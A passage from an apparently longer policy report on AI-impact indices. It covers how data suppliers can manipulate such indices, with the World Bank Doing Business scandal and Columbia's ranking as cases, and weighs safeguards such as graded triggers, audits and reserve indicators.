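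| Change three of China's data points | 78 | The Bank published this version |

For the last option, a few team leaders looked for data points that were open to some "reasonable question" and that would do the "least damage" to the rest of the report if changed. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, so the team could justify giving it more credit, and no other country had such a law, so no other score would change. The three changes added nearly one point to China's score and raised its rank by seven places.

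This method should worry anyone who builds an index on judgement. Each of the three changes might have been defensible if made for its own sake. The fault lay in looking for doubtful figures only in one country, and only where correcting them would help. An uncertainty analysis of the kind described earlier would have shown how little it takes to move a country seven places, but it can't show that somebody deliberately picked one end of the range.

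For the 2020 edition, Simeon Djankov, one of the index's founders and by then a director at the Bank, told the team to find a way to remove Jordan from the top of the list of most improved countries. An employee went to Jordan and reported that its data were right. The team then raised Saudi Arabia's score until it passed Jordan's, which also changed a figure for the United Arab Emirates because its tax system is similar to Saudi Arabia's. Djankov separately had the team ignore three reforms in Azerbaijan, which lowered its score by nearly two points and removed it from the list. He also brought forward a change to one indicator's scoring after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score.

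The internal auditors interviewed 15 members of the team. Nine said they had come under pressure to manipulate data, and eight of those said they had done so. Formal controls did little to stop them. The team made 112 changes to the 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions after circulating the drafts within the Bank. Nine of these changes were irregular and lacked a properly documented reason, yet five of the nine had passed all three layers of the team's review. Eleven people could unlock a country's submitted figures, and the software kept no record when they did.

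The Bank also sold governments advice on reforms, including on topics the index scored. Saudi Arabia was a large customer. In January 2019 Djankov gave a speech there predicting that the Bank's advice would bring significant gains in the index, and the altered data made his forecast come true. Machen and colleagues warn that such contracts can look like a scheme for countries to buy a better rank.

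### What the people named in the investigation dispute

Before WilmerHale began its investigation, the Bank's own reviews had established that staff altered the data. The dispute is about who caused the changes. Machen and colleagues conclude that Kim's aides pressed the team to find ways of raising China's rank, presumably at his direction, though they found no proof that he ordered illegitimate changes. Kim suggested to them that his staff might have misread his wish to be informed. The investigators also give Georgieva a key role, reporting that she took over the issue, brought in Djankov, and later thanked a senior manager for doing his "bit for multilateralism".

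Georgieva, who had become head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by the time the investigation appeared, said in a statement from the IMF (2021) that she disagreed "fundamentally" with its findings about her. According to BNN Bloomberg (2021), she said she had asked staff to double-check or triple-check the data but never to change the message. She also said, according to Gulf Times, that she had blocked the plan to add Hong Kong's data and that Kim's office was to blame for the manipulation. The investigators agree that she rejected the Hong Kong plan but dispute her account of what she asked for next. Djankov told them that he had played no part in revising the 2018 edition, but they did not believe him because emails and the Bank's door records contradicted his account. He defended his decision on Azerbaijan but admitted that he might have changed the scoring too hastily.

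Shanta Devarajan, who helped to oversee the report in 2017, supported Georgieva. *Economist magazine calls for Georgieva to quit IMF* quotes him as saying that he never felt pressure to change China's scores and that the lawyers had used only half of his statements. The IMF's executive board reviewed the evidence and kept Georgieva in her job. *IMF backs head Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* (Crutsinger and Kurtenbach, 2021) quotes the board's view that its review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role. The United States Treasury said that the investigation raised legitimate concerns but that, without more direct evidence, there was no basis for replacing her.

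The team leaders looked only for errors in China's data whose correction would raise its rank, whereas a check for accuracy would have looked for errors in both directions. This is good evidence that they understood the aim to be a higher rank. It is weaker evidence about Georgieva's exact instructions, since people who fear their managers often act on what they think those managers want.

The World Bank (2021) ended the Doing Business report on 16 September 2021, the day it published the investigation into the report's data irregularities. The Bank's earlier corrections had put China back at 85th. ThePrint reported that, with correct data, Saudi Arabia would not have led the list of improvers and Azerbaijan would have been among the top ten.

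### The successor and a university's figures

Business Ready (B-READY), the Bank's replacement for Doing Business, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It scores regulations, the public services that support them, and how well both work in practice, but has no overall ranking. The Bank surveys firms as well as experts, which makes it harder for a government to raise its score by changing a law that nobody applies. It also publishes detailed data so that outsiders can recalculate the scores.

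Dropping the overall rank removes the result that China's officials cared about. It also gives up much of the publicity that Mahbub ul Haq wanted for the Human Development Index, and journalists can still rank countries by averaging the three scores. The World Bank, which publishes B-READY, still depends for capital on the governments it scores, so it needs strong internal rules to protect its staff.

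Columbia University's case was simpler, since the university supplied wrong figures about itself. U.S. News & World Report ranks American universities partly on data they submit, and it had placed Columbia joint second. In February 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematician at Columbia, compared Columbia's data with other records, including the university's public list of classes. Columbia had reported that 82.5 percent of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Later that year it admitted errors and published a figure of 57.1 percent, and U.S. News moved it to 18th.

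Thaddeus needed no special access, because the class list was public. Anyone who doubts an AI company's figures for usage or computing capacity has much less to compare them with.

### What AI companies choose to disclose

AI companies hold most of the records on their users, their revenue and the number of chips they run. They can shape an index without falsifying anything, by choosing which figures to publish, in which categories and when. They gain from looking large to investors and small to competition authorities. As earlier sections described, accounting rules for revenue and the choice between consumer and business logs can each change a result.

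Research on AI and jobs already depends heavily on AI companies. TechEquity, an American advocacy group, examined 28 widely cited studies for *White-Collar Bloodbath or AI-Washing?* (2026). According to its summary, *AI & Jobs*, 13 find that AI is causing or will cause significant displacement, 13 find the effect unclear, and two expect new jobs to make up for any losses. More than half of the 13 that find displacement used an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do, in some cases the same model being assessed. Some of the most cited studies used only data from AI companies.

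TechEquity campaigns on technology policy, and its sample of studies cited in newspapers doesn't represent all research on the subject. Its judgement that the more rigorous studies are more uncertain depends on its own idea of rigour. But the count of data sources is easy to check, and it matters for an index because, if a few companies supply most of the inputs, one company's decision to stop publishing could end the series or leave a gap that the builder has to fill with guesses.

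A company has little to gain from an index that might lead to its taxes being raised. It could withdraw its data just as the index began to rise, leaving the builder short of evidence when readers most needed it. Contracts that guarantee several years of data would reduce this risk, but only for companies willing to sign.

### Employers' reasons for layoffs

Employers also decide what to say about their layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the totals for November 2026. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, gives the number of cuts blamed on AI that month, and *US job cuts soar 54% to highest level since 2020* (BenefitsPRO, 2025) gives the figures for 2025.

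| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts that employers blamed on AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | At most about 1,300 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The number of job cuts blamed on AI was 2.6 times as high in 2026 as in the same months of 2025, but their share of all job cuts was 4.4 times as high. The share grew faster because other cuts fell, above all in government, where announced cuts dropped by 92 percent after the mass layoffs of 2025. An index that used the share would count a fall in government layoffs as a rise in displacement by AI.

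The monthly figures are also erratic. Human Resources Director gives 54,836 cuts blamed on AI for the whole of 2025, which leaves only 142 for that December. By March 2026 the count was 15,341, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. A few large announcements can dominate a month. In November 2026 Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, which CFi.CN reports it will do through automation. Consumer products led all industries in job cuts that month, and Ohio, where the company is based, led all states, so this one plan probably accounts for much of the jump. The count includes jobs that may not disappear for years.

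Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers, "not just technology companies", were now linking AI to long-term plans. This could mean that AI is displacing workers in more industries, or only that companies in more industries are using AI to explain layoffs.

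Critics mostly object that an employer's stated reason for job cuts isn't an independent measure of the cause. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the data did not show AI replacing workers en masse. TechEquity argues that many companies cut staff to correct over-hiring in the pandemic or to impress investors, and then blamed AI. It points to earnings calls and financial filings that give other reasons, often in the same quarter. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research found that unemployment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022, slightly less than the 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. None of this rules out real displacement at particular firms, and unemployment figures miss much of the drop in hiring of young workers.

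The bias could easily reverse. Blaming AI for job cuts can currently make a company look efficient, but suppose a government charged employers $10,000 for each job they cut because of AI. A firm cutting 1,000 jobs would owe $10 million if it blamed AI and nothing if it blamed economic conditions. The count would fall sharply in the first year, and ministers could present the fall as a success. An index should therefore treat the Challenger figures as a record of the reasons employers give for job cuts and keep them out of the displacement score.

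### Governments that want to look strong or harmless

A government courting investors wants a high score for AI capacity, but it may prefer a low score for concentrated power or for its police's use of AI. A country under export controls has a reason to hide chips that it obtained despite them, while one that wants to deter a rival may exaggerate what it owns. A government's figures can therefore be too high for one indicator and too low for another in the same index.

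Governments also supply statistics that look neutral, such as labour's share of income. Falsifying these would be hard to hide in a country with an independent statistical office. Cancelling a survey or cutting its sample is less conspicuous, and it leaves the index builder with a gap in the data but no false figure to expose.

### Rules that depend on a number

Some proposals already tie policy to a measurement. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic published a policy framework with three tiers based on the level of unemployment, along with $350 million for research and other programmes. Digital Applied calls the response "self-interested", since Anthropic's models help to cause the disruption. But unemployment is a sensible trigger in one respect, because government statisticians measure it by surveying households, without data from AI companies. However, it also rises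 in recessions that AI did not cause. This hardly matters if the response is support for people without work, who need it in any case, but it matters a great deal if the response is a tax on AI companies.

Researchers at the University of Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020 to address concentrated wealth. AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a set fraction of the world's output, at a rate that rises in steps. Competition law already uses a concentration index as a trigger. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a merger that raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by more than 100 points, to above 1,800, is presumed illegal, though the companies can rebut this with evidence.

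None of these depends on a composite index. Using one as a trigger would add the builder's choices to the errors in the data, and a sharp threshold works badly with both. Suppose an index of displacement has a true value of 0.50 in ordinary years and 0.65 in years of serious displacement, that 5 of every 100 years are serious, and that each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The table shows the expected results over 100 years for three thresholds.

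| Threshold | False alarms | Serious years caught | Serious years missed | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.575 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 58% |
| 0.60 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 34% |
| 0.65 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5% |

With the threshold halfway between the two true values, the index misclassifies one year in 15. More than half of its alarms are false because ordinary years are much more common than serious ones. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes nearly all the false alarms but misses half of the serious years. Waiting for two high readings in a row reduces false alarms if the errors are independent, but many errors persist from one year to the next, and workers who have lost their jobs would wait a year longer for help.

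A sharp threshold also rewards gaming. If AI companies owe a levy of $10 billion whenever the index is above 0.60, then moving it from 0.61 to 0.59 is worth $10 billion to them. The change to China's data was half that size on the same scale. A graded levy reduces the stakes:

$$\text{levy} = \$10\text{bn} \times \frac{CI - 0.50}{0.20}$$

for values of the index between 0.50 and 0.70, with no levy below that range and the full $10 billion above it. Now the same shift saves the companies $1 billion, and an honest error of 0.02 costs them or the public the same amount. The drawback is that companies gain a little from shaving the index at every level in the range, not only near one point. The government's income from the levy also becomes harder to predict. For measures that can't be graded, such as breaking up a company, the merger guidelines suggest a better use of a threshold, which is to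 start an inquiry that both sides can contest.

### Defences and their costs

Legislators could require companies to report data on AI. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large American companies to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs related to AI. Compulsory reports would fill gaps, but they would still rely on employers' explanations for the layoffs. Factual questions would be more reliable, such as how many jobs a firm cut, which AI systems it bought that year and what those systems now do. These reports would be costly to prepare and would contain trade secrets, so a statistical office would have to keep them confidential, and outsiders couldn't check them. A national law also can't compel reports from a company that keeps its records abroad.

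Researchers can avoid relying on data from companies with a stake in the results by surveying workers, estimating computing capacity from chip shipments and electricity use, and paying testers to measure what AI systems do. This costs more and takes longer than copying a company's figures, but it is probably worth the money for the two or three indicators that account for most of the change in an index. Company data can be used for the other indicators.

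Auditors can check the data and the calculation. After the scandal, the Bank's managers agreed to recirculate any late changes at least two weeks before publication and to publish the reasons for scoring decisions. Machen and colleagues recommended routine audits by outsiders, keeping rankings within the team until the report was final, and giving outside researchers the underlying data. They also wanted written rules, because employees who objected to a late change in 2019 could not point to a written rule that it broke. Audits also depend on staff being willing to speak up. The Doing Business team stayed silent for more than two years after the first changes because they feared retaliation, and some of them were on short contracts that managers could decline to renew.

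Index builders can also keep a few indicators in reserve, collecting them every year without publishing them. If the published measure of concentration falls after companies learn how it works, while a reserve measure based on which firms customers could switch to stays level, companies may have learned to move the published figure. Secrecy conflicts with Sen's view that people should be able to debate an index's weights, and a builder who could swap indicators in private could also cheat. Builders could limit both problems by depositing the list of reserve indicators with an outside body at the start and publishing the data after two years. Each reserve indicator stops working as a check once companies know about it, so builders need a supply of new ones.

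Finally, the organisation that owns the method should not sell advice to those it scores or depend on them for money. The World Bank did both. For an AI index, this rules out a single large grant from an AI company and makes a government department an awkward host. A university institute or charity could more easily resist pressure if it had many small funders, a published method and a director whom no funder can dismiss. But it would have less money and less access to company data than a body the companies trusted, so it might have to publish fewer indicators.
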